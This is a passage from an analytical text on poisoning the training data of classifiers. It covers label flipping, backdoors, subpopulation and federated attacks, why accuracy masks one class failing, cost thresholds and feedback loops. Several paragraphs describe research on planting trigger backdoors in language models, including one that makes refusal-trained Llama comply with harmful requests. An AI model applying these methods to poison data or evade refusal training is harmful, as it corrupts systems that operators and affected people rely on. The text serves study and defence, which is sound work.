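An attacker may need ten times as much poison for a training set ten times as large, depending on whether clean examples contradict the poison. Researchers usually report poison as a share of the training set, which suggests that the amount needed always grows in proportion to the set.

Suppose the screening example grows to 100,000 cases with the same mix. Group B now has 2,400 positives among 4,000 cases, and hiding it takes 401 chosen flips instead of 41. The number of flips has grown with the training set, but their share of it is still about 0.4%. More flips are needed because they must turn the majority of group B's labels from positive to negative, and the group is now ten times as large.

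Now suppose the attacker adds 50 positive cases that carry a mark found on no clean case, and labels them all negative. Every marked case in the training set is then labeled negative, whether the rest of the set has 10,000 cases or 100,000. No clean case contradicts the false rule that marked cases are negative. The same thing happened in SpamBayes with a name that had never appeared in the filter's training mail. After n attack messages, the name's smoothed score is (0.5 + n) / (1 + n), regardless of the amount of clean mail.

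Large language models, which learn to predict text, behave similarly. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes from scratch and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained the start of a real document, the trigger and random text. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but with 250 it worked in every model from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

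A second experiment is closer to classification, because the model either complies or refuses, much as a classifier either flags a case or doesn't. Souly and colleagues trained an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests, and used poisoned examples to teach it to comply when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

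This suggests that a large training set offers little protection against a backdoor in a classifier either, provided the trigger is rare in clean data. The number of poisoned examples needed probably depends on the trigger, the model and the training method, so 250 might not be enough for an image or malware classifier. Even in language models, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

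The result also doesn't apply to attacks on general accuracy. In those attacks, clean examples do contradict the poisoned ones, and enlarging the training set can reduce the damage by more than the drop in the poison's share would explain. Lu and colleagues repeated two older attacks on classifiers of 1s and 7s, keeping the poison at 3% of the training data, and both attacks did less damage as the training set grew. Biggio and colleagues' result with a single poisoned image among 100 therefore probably overstates the effect of 1% poison in a large collection.

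### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

Clean data can even help an attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), researchers took a small network that could already read digits and trained it further on a mix of poisoned and clean images. They stamped a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7, then added 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. They tested the network on images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the patch, though these digits had never carried it in training.

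| Data added to the poisoned set | Patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s classified as 7 |
|---|---|
| None | 9.8% |
| 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 | 60.5% |
| 9,000 clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 | 6.2% |

Without the clean 0s to 4s, every such digit in the new training data had both the patch and the label 7, so the network could learn to predict the label from either the patch or the digit's shape. When the clean images were included, the same shapes also appeared without the patch and with their true labels, so only the patch distinguished the digits labelled 7. The network then classified other digits with the patch as 7s too. At most 0.3% of the test digits without the patch were misclassified as 7s.

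The added clean data mainly changed which digits the backdoor affected. Patched images of 0 to 4 were almost always classified as 7s with or without it, so an operator testing only those digits would have found the backdoor either way. An operator who tested only the other digits before mixing in the clean data might have judged the poisoned batch nearly harmless.

Clarke and colleagues found a stronger version of the effect in language models. They told one model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user named Michael. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the second copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and answered everyone else in English.

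They explain this with a simple regression model. The share of the hidden behaviour that passes to the trained model is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀))

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists blaming the task (a) or the trigger (c) for the behaviour. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and identical tasks, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 3% on their own and 76% with 100,000 clean examples. With only 100 poisoned examples, L can't exceed about 6% however much clean data there is. The experiments also showed a minimum, which was about 500 poisoned lists for the model in the German test.

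For classifiers, the evidence comes from one small network and one deliberately confusing training set. In an ordinary backdoor attack, such as Khan and Abusager's, the training set already contains plenty of clean images of the same classes, so extra clean data can remove little confusion. The finding matters most when a developer tests a new batch of data separately, because a classifier trained on that batch alone may show little of the backdoor that appears once the batch is added to the rest of the training set.

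## Why accuracy can stay the same while one class fails

Suppose an attacker wants a traffic classifier to mistake trucks (the source class) for cars (the target class). If trucks are rare, the model can misclassify every truck and still classify almost everything correctly.

### How far accuracy can fall

Accuracy is an average of the recall of each class, weighted by how common the class is among the test cases:

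accuracy = (share of class 1 × recall of class 1) + (share of class 2 × recall of class 2) + …

If poisoning lowers the recall of one class from r to r′ and changes nothing else, only one term changes. If β is that class's share of the test cases, then

fall in accuracy = β × (r − r′)

Lower recall on one class can reduce overall accuracy by at most β × r, where β is the class's share of cases and r is the clean model's recall on it, because recall can't go below zero. For a class that makes up 2% of cases and that the clean model recognised 90% of the time, the limit is 1.8 percentage points. This limit applies to every type of model and method of poisoning.

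In the screening example, positives are 10% of cases and recall is 78%, so the limit on the accuracy loss is 7.8 points. When 445 random flips stop the classifier from flagging anything, accuracy falls by only 5.6 points, because the classifier also stops raising its 220 false alarms, which adds 2.2 points back. Other attacks on one class can offset part of the accuracy loss in the same way, because the model no longer mistakes other cases for members of that class.

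Losses this small are hard to distinguish from chance variation. If a model is about 90% accurate, its scores on two random test sets of 1,000 cases can differ by 2.6 points. Reusing the same test cases makes the comparison more precise, but retraining changes some predictions even when the data are clean.

### What happens to the target class

If all the misclassified cases go to the target class, its recall doesn't suffer but its precision does. Suppose the model made no mistakes before the attack. If the target class has a share t of the cases and absorbs a further share s, then

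precision of the target class = t / (t + s)

The vehicle shares in this table come from a collection of traffic recordings.

| What the poisoned model does | Fall in accuracy | Precision of the target class |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal classes absorbs another | 10 points | 50% |
| Cars (84.4% of cases) absorb all trucks (2.7%) | 2.7 points | 97% |
| Trucks absorb 3.2% of the cars | 2.7 points | 50% |

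When the model labels every truck as a car, only 3% of its "car" answers are wrong. When it instead labels a few cars as trucks, accuracy falls by the same amount and the model still recognises nearly 97% of cars, but half of its "truck" answers are wrong. A rare class can therefore lose nearly all its recall or half its precision without much effect on accuracy.

Macro-recall is more sensitive than accuracy when class sizes differ. The traffic recordings have six classes, so misclassifying every truck would lower macro-recall by 16.7 points. When class sizes are equal, macro-recall equals accuracy and adds no information.

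This also limits what macro-F1 can show. Khan and Abusager found that randomly flipped labels lowered macro-F1 by 6.8 points and accuracy by 6.6 in the linear SVM's worst result on clothing. They concluded that the damage was not confined to a few classes. That is likely for random flips, but the two figures are weak evidence for it. The drops would be similar if one of ten equal classes absorbed two thirds of another, with accuracy falling by 6.7 points and macro-F1 by 7.5.

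### Flipping one class in shared training

Federated learning lets many devices train one model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the devices. Each device trains it on its own examples and returns the new weights, and the server averages them. The server never sees the labels, so a participant can easily falsify them.

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) divided the CIFAR-10 photographs among 50 simulated participants and drew five participants for each of 200 training rounds. The malicious participants relabelled all their images of the source class as the target class, then trained as instructed. When 10% of participants were malicious, about 500 images had false labels, which is 10% of the 5,000 source-class images and 1% of the whole training set. The table shows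 the average change in recall over ten runs, in percentage points.

| Attack | Source class | Target class | All other classes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planes relabelled as birds | −6.28 | +1.58 | 0.34 |
| Cars relabelled as trucks | −6.22 | +2.28 | 0.16 |
| Dogs relabelled as cats | −6.12 | +3.00 | 0.17 |

Each class makes up a tenth of the test images, so these changes lowered accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.5 points. On pictures of clothing, the source class lost 2 to 10 points of recall, and the other classes together changed by at most 0.2 points.

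Recall for dogs fell by 25 points when 20% of participants were malicious, by 50 points when 30% were, and to zero when 40% were. Accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs made up a tenth of the test images and the clean model had recognised about 69% of them, so missing every dog could by itself lower accuracy by only 6.9 points. Better results on the other classes offset about 3 of those points, probably in large part because the model no longer mistook cats for dogs. Precision for cats must have fallen, however. If the model classified nearly all of the 1,000 test dogs as cats, about half or more of its "cat" answers were wrong.

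Tolpegin and colleagues found that how often the clean model confused two classes was a poor predictor of which attack would work best. The model mistook dogs for cats 200 times and planes for birds only 16 times, but the attack on planes often did more damage.

### Why the other classes are mostly unharmed

A network with ten classes has one output for each class. Training on an image adjusts each output in proportion to y − p, where y is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the other nine, and p is the network's estimated probability for that class. Suppose the network assigns a picture of a dog an 80% chance of being a dog, 15% of being a cat and 5% of being anything else.

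| Output | Correction if the label is "dog" | Correction if the label is "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | +0.20 | −0.80 |
| Cat | −0.15 | +0.85 |
| Other eight together | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The false label reverses the corrections to the dog and cat outputs and leaves the corrections to the other eight unchanged. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, point out that honest and malicious participants therefore keep pulling those two outputs in opposite directions, while pulling the others in the same direction. All ten outputs share the network's earlier layers, which may be why the other classes still change a little.

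The damage also depends on the data set and the model. When Jebreel and colleagues simulated attackers who relabelled handwritten 7s as 1s, a small network trained by ordinary weight averaging suffered little damage. When the attackers relabelled dogs as cats in CIFAR-10, the damage to a much larger network grew with the share of attackers.

### Recovery after the poisoning stops

A shared model can recover quickly when the false labels stop. In one experiment, Tolpegin and colleagues allowed malicious participants only in the first 75 rounds. Recall for the source class dropped during those rounds, then recovered and ended roughly level with a clean model's. A few of the CIFAR-10 runs needed 50 to 100 extra rounds to recover.

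The final model depends heavily on who takes part in the last round. When at least one malicious participant took part in that round, source recall was on average 12 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on the clothing dataset than when none did. If five of 50 participants are malicious and the server draws five at random, about 58% of rounds contain no malicious participant. The average loss of 6 points on CIFAR-10 therefore probably combines models with almost no damage and models that lost about twice that much.

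An attacker can exploit this by keeping malicious devices available when honest ones are not. Tolpegin and colleagues cite Google's keyboard app, which trains only on phones that are charging and connected to Wi-Fi, so many honest phones are absent during the day. When malicious devices made up at least 10% of the pool and were available more often than honest ones, recall for the source class could fall by more than 20 percentage points.

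The model can recover here because honest participants keep retraining it on correct labels. If the training set is fixed, the false labels remain in every round, and further training may only help the model memorise them.

### Trucks that sound like cars

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, tested how few labels must be changed to make a classifier miss a rare class. The data were about 9,600 sound clips of single vehicles at intersections in Melbourne. Cars made up 84.4% of the clips and trucks 2.7%, or about 260 clips. Dahme relabelled some of the training trucks as cars, trained a small network on spectrograms, which are images of sound, and averaged the results of three runs at each poisoning rate.

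| Truck labels flipped | Overall accuracy | Trucks classified as cars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.6% | about 0% |
| 48 | 87.6% | 95.7% |
| 96 | 87.4% | 94.9% |
| 192 | 86.4% | 95.7% |

The 48 false labels are 0.5% of the clips. Dahme also argues that losing a class can't lower accuracy by more than the class's share of the cases, so an operator who watches only accuracy may miss the failure of a rare class. That maximum drop is the limit above when the class's recall was 100% before the failure. The argument is sound, but the experiment is much less convincing.

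The test set contained very few trucks. Dahme reports that in a related run the model classified 94.87% of trucks as cars, which matches 37 of 39. The average over three runs, 95.7%, matches 112 of 117. With 39 trucks per run, each truck changes a run's result by 2.6 percentage points.

The attack also could not have relabelled 192 trucks, because Dahme puts the number in the training set at about 182. If it had relabelled all of them, the model would have had no examples labelled "truck" to learn from, but the result is the same as with 48 flips.

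The unchanged accuracy is harder to explain. If 39 trucks are 2.7% of the test set, the set has about 1,440 clips, and missing 37 trucks that the model used to recognise should lower accuracy by 2.6 points. Dahme's figures show no fall. A program that always answered "car" would score 84.4%, only 3.2 points less than the clean model. The paper doesn't give the clean model's recall for trucks. If it was already low, the attack would have added few errors on trucks, so accuracy would have changed little.

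It's also surprising that 48 flips were enough, because they left about 74% of the training trucks with correct labels. By the share-of-labels rule, the model should still recognise any kind of clip that is almost always a truck. It should start missing trucks only in kinds of clip where the true share of trucks is between 50% and 68%.

Both results would be less puzzling if most trucks sounded much like cars. Suppose most of the trucks were in a group of similar clips that was 60% trucks and 40% cars. The clean model would call everything in that group a truck. After the attack, the model would misclassify 37 more trucks but correctly classify about 25 more cars, so accuracy would fall by only 0.9 points. But then the clean model was never good at telling trucks from cars. The experiment suggests that a few dozen false labels can stop a model from recognising a rare class it has barely learned,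 but it is poor evidence that they could do the same to a class the model recognises well.

### Groups inside a class

The same limit applies to groups smaller than a class. If a group is 1% of the test cases, misclassifying all of it lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point, provided nothing else changes.

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) presents attacks on particular groups of examples. In the main method, the attacker uses a separate collection of similar data and a neural network to sort the examples into 100 groups. The attacker then gives examples from one group the same wrong label and adds them to the victim's training set. In one test on CIFAR-10, adding 126 images to a training set of 25,000 raised the error rate in the chosen group by 74 percentage points.

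The damage depended on how many false examples the attacker added for each genuine member of the group. These are the averages for the five most affected groups when the classifier was a large pretrained network.

| False examples per genuine one | Share of the group's labels that are false | Rise in the group's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 29 points |
| 1 | 50% | 62 points |
| 2 | 67% | 63 points |

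Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fragile Giants* why the halfway point matters. A model that has to give a whole group the same answer follows the majority of the group's labels, as it did with group B in the screening example. Real networks don't treat every group as a unit, so their answers for some members can change before the halfway point, and their answers for others may not change at all.

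Larger models seem more vulnerable, perhaps because they can learn a separate rule for a small group. Using one false example for each genuine one, Jagielski and colleagues raised the error rate by 33 percentage points in a small network and by 62 in a large one. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues found the same tendency in 1,626 poisoning experiments on images and text.

These attacks also affected cases outside the chosen group. In the large network, with one false example per genuine one, the error rate on all other images rose by an average of 1.3 points. The chosen group was about 1% of the data, so the 62-point rise in its error rate lowered overall accuracy by about 0.6 points. Roughly two thirds of the total loss came from outside the group. Some of this loss may be ordinary variation between training runs, since the error rate outside the group fell slightly in one film-review model.

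Knowing the design of the victim's network also gave the attacker a large advantage. When Jagielski and colleagues used a different network to find the groups, error rose by about 16 points instead of 62.

Attackers can instead target a group defined by age, sex or race. In a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, adding two false records for each genuine one lowered accuracy for Black women who were high school graduates from 91.4% to 76.7%. In a model that classified faces by gender, poisoning lowered accuracy for Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60 from 100% to 60%. The loss was 40 points at all three poisoning levels, which suggests that the test set had only a handful of these faces. The network's only input was pixels, so it must have learned to distinguish the group from the images.

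Some groups are much easier to attack than others. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports large differences on the same income data, even with stronger attacks. Harm to a small group is easier to miss, but Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues cite earlier work on linear SVMs that found no link between a group's size and its vulnerability.

### When only one group's diagnoses are false

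In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) poisoned the training data of a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. They chose one group of patients by age, sex or both, and relabelled between 5% and 100% of its pneumonia cases as normal. The miss rate rose in that group and often in similar groups. For example, an attack on patients aged 60 to 80 also affected those aged 40 to 60.

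The threshold was set with Youden's J statistic, which amounts to minimising balanced error. That would correct for random label flips that affect all positives at the same rate, but a single threshold can't correct for flips in only one group. Lowering it enough to detect the positive patients in that group would cause more false alarms among everyone else.

The bias also appeared when Kulkarni and colleagues tested the poisoned models on two outside collections of X-rays. They scored how steeply the chosen group's miss rate rose, relative to the overall rate, as they flipped more labels. For patients aged 60 to 80, the score was 2.54 on the original collection and 2.45 and 2.41 on the outside ones. The models had evidently learned something about patients in this age group that held across collections.

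Kulkarni and colleagues call such attacks undetectable because they harm one group without affecting overall performance. Overall performance can stay nearly the same if the group is small, but not if it is large. If women had half of the pneumonia cases and the model missed all of theirs, overall recall would fall by about half. Their score may also make the attacks look more selective than they are. It compares each group with the overall rate, so when there are only two groups, one must look better whenever the other looks worse.

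Defences can cause the same kind of hidden damage. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) found that several methods for removing poisoned data lowered accuracy on under-represented groups.

### Backdoors and rare classes

A backdoor can leave even the recall of every class unchanged, as in Khan and Abusager's experiments, because the errors appear only on inputs that carry the trigger, and a clean test set contains none. In actual use, accuracy can fall by at most the share of inputs that carry the trigger, which is 0.01 percentage points if an attacker marks one file in 10,000. Attacks on natural groups are different because an ordinary test set will contain some members of the group if it is large enough.

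Unequal class sizes can make a backdoor more effective. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed training images of handwritten digits until there were 200 times as many zeros as any other digit. They put a trigger on some of the other digits and labelled those images as zeros. In one set of tests, they used faint triggers and poisoned 0.3% of the training set each time.

| Attack | Success rate, equal classes | Success rate, 200 to 1 | AUC, 200 to 1 |
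|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a small fixed pattern) | 13.8% | 21.8% | 98.9% |
| ISSBA (a nearly invisible pattern) | 30.2% | 53.3% | 98.8% |
| WaNet (a slight warping of the image) | 35.8% | 55.1% | 98.9% |

The success rate rose for all nine attacks tested. The unequal training set was much smaller, so the attacker needed about 18 poisoned images, compared with 180 in the equal one. With a stronger trigger, the same poisoning rate gave a success rate above 95% in the unequal set.

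Lin and colleagues attribute this to the model's bias towards the largest class. A model trained on thousands of zeros and only about 30 examples of each other digit already tends to classify ambiguous images as zeros, so the trigger doesn't have to change the model's output as much. But such a model may also mistake some unmarked digits for zeros, and those mistakes would count as successful attacks if the images carried the trigger. The high AUC doesn't rule this out, because AUC measures how well the model ranks the images, not which class it assigns them. Part of the increase may therefore be ordinary error on rare classes.

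In Dahme's experiment, the trigger made no difference. He added a white square of 12 by 12 pixels to the spectrograms of the relabelled trucks, but the model classified 94.87% of test trucks as cars whether or not they had the square.

A backdoor can stay hidden only if the model still recognises the source class when the trigger is absent. To learn that difference, the model needs enough correctly labelled examples without the trigger, just as the model in Clarke and colleagues' experiment needed clean digits to contrast with the patched ones. Lin and colleagues poisoned about 7% of the images in the small classes, while Dahme relabelled about 26% of the trucks. If an attacker poisons too much of a rare class, the model may fail on the whole class, and anyone who checks its recall for that class will see the damage without knowing about the trigger.

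## How wrong predictions become wrong decisions

A wrong prediction does harm only when people or software act on it. A score above the threshold triggers an action that affects someone. If poisoned data has changed the score, these later steps still work as designed, but their input is wrong.

Some systems act on a prediction automatically, as when a bank's software declines a card payment or a mail filter moves a message to the spam folder without anyone looking at it first. In other systems, a flag only sends the case to a person, who can dismiss a false alarm with little harm beyond the time spent reviewing it. But reviewers usually see only flagged cases, so they can't catch the ones the classifier misses. Human review therefore gives some protection against poisoning that lowers precision and almost none against poisoning that lowers recall.

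### What each rule costs

Suppose the classifier in the screening example looks for fraud, where a miss costs 1,000 and a false alarm costs 20. Or suppose it filters mail, where blocking a legitimate message costs 50 and letting a spam message through costs 1. These are the costs on 10,000 clean cases.

| Groups flagged | Misses | False alarms | Cost in fraud detection | Cost in mail filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
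| None | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| A | 460 | 60 | 461,200 | 3,460 |
| A, B | 220 | 220 | 224,400 | 11,220 |
| A, B, C | 60 | 460 | 69,200 | 23,060 |
| All | 0 | 9,000 | 180,000 | 450,000 |

With unpoisoned labels and a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags A and B. Relabelling 30% of the positives as negative leaves only A flagged, which more than doubles the cost of fraud but cuts the mail filter's cost by about 70%. Relabelling 30% of the negatives as positive makes the classifier flag C as well, which lowers the cost of fraud but raises the mail filter's cost. Accuracy is 94.8% after either attack, so it doesn't show which one raises the cost in each case.

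An attack can save money here only because 0.5 was the wrong threshold to begin with. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general rule, which is to choose the class with the lowest expected cost. If correct decisions cost nothing, flagging a case with probability p costs (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm) on average, and not flagging it costs p × (cost of a miss). Flagging is cheaper when p is above

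(cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

For fraud, the threshold is 20 / 1,020, or about 2%, so the operator should flag groups A, B and C. At a threshold of 0.5, even the clean classifier leads to greater losses than flagging every case. For mail, the threshold is 50 / 51, or about 98%. No group reaches it, because even in group A one message in ten is legitimate, so the operator would lose the least by not filtering at all.

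Many classifiers nevertheless use a threshold of 0.5 because it is the default. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide in the documentation for the widely used machine learning library scikit-learn, calls this default "most likely not optimal". Its example is a set of German credit records in which accepting a bad borrower costs five times as much as rejecting a good one. By the formula, a lender with those costs should turn down anyone with more than a one in six chance of being a bad borrower.

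Thresholds in practice can fall on either side of 0.5. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) derives them for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to stroke, and also counts the costs of correct decisions. The threshold is 0.381 if the assumed probability of a stroke is 2.5%, and 0.218 if it is 5.5%. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) deals with donated kidneys, and a false positive there keeps a kidney in the standard order of offers when the kidney should leave that order. In the main results, a false positive counts twice as much as a false negative, which gives a threshold of two thirds.

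A poisoning attack may benefit one party and harm another. *POTs* (2018) proposes poisoning as a way for people to push back against automated systems that harm them. In a simulation, a group of people added 10 loan applications to a bank's 800 training examples. After the bank retrained its model, wrongful denials in the group the attack was meant to help fell by nine, but the model wrongly granted more loans, and the bank would have borne the losses on them.

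### A cheaper threshold has a different weak spot

If the fraud team adopts the 2% threshold, relabelling 30% of the positives changes no decisions, because the estimate for group C falls only from 40% to 28%. Relabelling 30% of the negatives raises the estimate for group D from 0.7% to 30.5%, so the classifier flags all 10,000 cases and the cost rises from 69,200 to 180,000. At a 50% threshold, the same attack saved the team 155,200.

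The threshold also changes how many label flips it takes to alter a decision. At 50%, hiding a group took 167 random flips among the positives, and getting one flagged took 1,500 among the negatives. At 2%, hiding group C takes 951 flips, while getting group D flagged takes only about 115. The low threshold suits a business that wants to avoid misses, but it is close to the estimates for ordinary customers, so a small rise in those estimates can make the system treat them as suspects.

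Equal flip rates are no longer harmless either. Menon and colleagues showed in 2016 that if a share ρ of labels is flipped in both classes, a true threshold of t corresponds to

t + ρ × (1 − 2t)

on the poisoned estimates. This equals t only when t is 0.5. With 30% of both classes flipped, the fraud team would have to raise its threshold from 2% to 31% to keep making the same decisions. If it doesn't know about the flips, it flags everyone.

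Any distortion of the estimates can have this effect, whether or not an attacker caused it. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives the example of a screening test in which lowering the threshold from 0.5 to one third cut the expected cost by 17.4%. An overconfident model estimated one group's risk at 22.9% when the true risk was 40%, which put the group below the threshold and eliminated the entire reduction.

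### Reviewing a fixed number of cases

Some teams rank the cases and work down the list until they run out of time, rather than using a threshold. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, describe clinicians who want to find the k patients most in need of treatment, where k may depend on available resources.

Here is how a team that always reviews the top 1,000 cases compares with one that reviews everything above 0.5.

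| Training labels | Cases above 0.5 | Positives among them | Positives in the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1,000 | 780 | 780 |
| 30% of positives flipped | 600 | 540 | 780 |
| 30% of negatives flipped | 1,400 | 940 | 780 |
| 81 chosen positives in group B flipped | 600 | 540 | 700 |

Random flips within each class preserve the ranking, so the team with the fixed workload still reviews the same cases. An attacker who flips the labels of 81 chosen positives in group B can push that group below group C in the ranking, and the team then spends 400 of its reviews on C instead of B. It loses 80 positives as a result, while the team with the threshold loses 240.

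Labeling errors can do more harm when a team reviews more cases. If the careless contractor from the earlier example gets 45% of group D's labels wrong, D ranks above C but still below B. This doesn't affect a team that reviews 1,000 cases, but a team that reviews 1,400 uses its last 400 reviews on group D, where it finds about three positives instead of the 160 it would have found in C.

Ranking has its own cost. In the fraud example, a team that stops at 1,000 cases pays 224,400 every time, although reviewing another 400 would reduce that to 69,200. The fixed workload protects the team from poisoned estimates because the team doesn't use them to decide how many cases to review.

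### Poisoned prices and budgets

Other systems use the estimated probability itself, so they need accurate probabilities as well as a correct ranking. An insurer might charge each customer the expected loss, and a bank might add up the estimates for all its cases to decide how much money to set aside.

| Training labels | Expected number of frauds | Expected loss at 1,000 each | Expected loss per case in group D |
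|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 7 |
| 30% of positives flipped | 700 | 700,000 | 5 |
| 30% of negatives flipped | 3,700 | 3,700,000 | 305 |
| 30% of both flipped | 3,400 | 3,400,000 | 303 |

Flipping the labels of 30% of both classes changed no decision at a threshold of 0.5 and left AUC at 0.957, but here it raises the price for the safest customers to more than 40 times what it was. A company that tested its model only for accuracy and ranking would miss the error. Customers in group D would probably notice sooner, because a competitor whose model was trained on correct labels could charge them 7.

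### More alerts than staff can handle

After 30% of the negatives are relabelled, the classifier with its threshold at 0.5 raises 1,400 alerts, of which 940 are real. Suppose the staff can handle 1,000. If they start with the highest scores, they work through groups A and B and find 780 positives, the same number as before the attack. If they take alerts in order of arrival, they find only about 671. The classifier's recall is 94%, but the staff then find only 67% of the positives, compared with 78% using the clean classifier.

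This attack lowered the cost of fraud from 224,400 to 69,200 when there were enough staff to check every alert, but the cost was about 335,000 when staff could check only 1,000 alerts, in order of arrival. An attacker can therefore get frauds through by causing more false alarms, provided the staff are already busy.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on alert fatigue in the teams that watch company networks for attacks. It attributes the fatigue to a conflict between detection rules that aim for high recall and analysts' limited time. Faced with many false alarms, analysts start to suppress whole types of alert, skim by severity, or rely too heavily on their tools' severity scores. According to the survey, skilled attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots. In one large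 operation the survey cites, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

Fatigue may also make analysts worse at judging the alerts they do open. The survey supports this with analysts' own impressions and practitioner reports, which are weaker evidence than measured error rates. The calculation above assumes that analysts judge every alert they open correctly.

### Retraining on the system's own decisions

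Many operators retrain their classifiers on recent cases, and the labels often depend on which cases the classifier flagged. Reviewers check the flagged cases and record what they find. Nobody checks the rest, so the operator records them as negative.

Suppose an attacker has relabelled 30% of the positives, so the classifier flags only group A. The operator then throws out the old training set, including the poisoned labels, and retrains on 10,000 new cases. This table shows the share of each group that receives a positive label, depending on which groups the old classifier flagged.

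| Group | Truly positive | Labelled positive if only A was flagged | Labelled positive if A, B and C were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| B | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| C | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| D | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |

If only group A was flagged, the new classifier learns to treat everyone in group B as negative. It flags only A again, so the next set of labels has the same gap, and recall stays at 54% even though no poisoned examples remain. False alarms, however, are corrected when reviewers check the flagged cases. If the attacker had relabelled negatives as positives instead, reviewers would have checked group C, found that 60% of it was harmless and recorded this. The retrained classifier would then have stopped flagging C and flagged only A and B again.

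The operator can't see the lasting damage in its own figures. Against the recorded labels, the classifier that flags only A has a recall of 100% and an accuracy of 99.4%, because the records contain no positives outside group A. Its ranking is also worse, because B, C and D now all get an estimate of zero, which lowers AUC on the true labels from 0.957 to 0.767. A team that always reviews the top 1,000 cases avoids this damage, since it never stops checking group B.

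Going back to clean data may not be enough either. If the operator recovers 10,000 correctly labelled cases and adds the self-labelled ones, the retrained classifier still doesn't flag group B once there are more than 2,000 self-labelled cases. Labels from outside help only if there are many of them. For example, cardholders report some frauds that the bank missed, but they would have to report more than five sixths of those in group B before the retrained classifier flagged the group again.

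De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, define the selective labels problem as a bias that arises when past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. Lending is the standard example, because a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, point out that a bank that wrongly accepts a type of borrower soon sees the defaults and stops, while a bank that wrongly rejects one never gets the data that would correct the mistake. They propose accepting some doubtful applicants in order to learn from them.

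In medicine, whether a patient has a label usually depends on whether a doctor ordered a test. Chang and colleagues note that many models for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, count untested patients as negative. If doctors test one group less often than its risk warrants, the model can learn that the group is healthier than it is, and doctors who follow the model will go on testing it too little. The researchers also found that this doesn't harm one group more than the other if both have the same features and the same risks, because the model can't tell them apart and its errors fall on both equally. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) explains that leaving out untested patients can discard much of the data and produce a model that doesn't work for the kind of patient who rarely gets tested.

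False alarms are corrected only if someone checks them before the label goes into the records. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, simulated a system without that check. The model predicts which intensive care patients will die within 48 hours. If it wrongly marks a patient as dying, the simulated doctors switch to palliative care, the patient dies, and the records show the prediction as correct. The researchers updated the model every year on hospital records and assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm came true.

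How much the models deteriorated depended on how many false alarms they raised at the start. With an initial false positive rate of 20%, a network with four hidden layers got worse much faster than logistic regression because it could memorise the false labels. Updating more often made little difference when the researchers kept all the old data. Frequent updates did more harm when the researchers discarded old cases as new ones came in, since labels produced by the models themselves then took up a growing share of the training set.

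Adam and colleagues also cite an analysis by Malik (2020) of Zillow, a property website whose price estimates can influence the prices that later estimates learn from. Malik found that Zillow's model amplified errors in house prices, particularly by inflating prices after an overestimate. No attacker was involved, but a poisoned price model could spread its errors in the same way.

More data can hide the feedback loop that forms when a classifier's predictions become its training data. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) describes an image classifier that labelled part of its own future training data over 90 rounds, as the training set grew from 50,000 to 500,000 images. The classifier's bias towards predicting "dog" increased, yet its accuracy rose by 2.4% when it supplied half of the new labels and by 1.6% when it supplied 80%.

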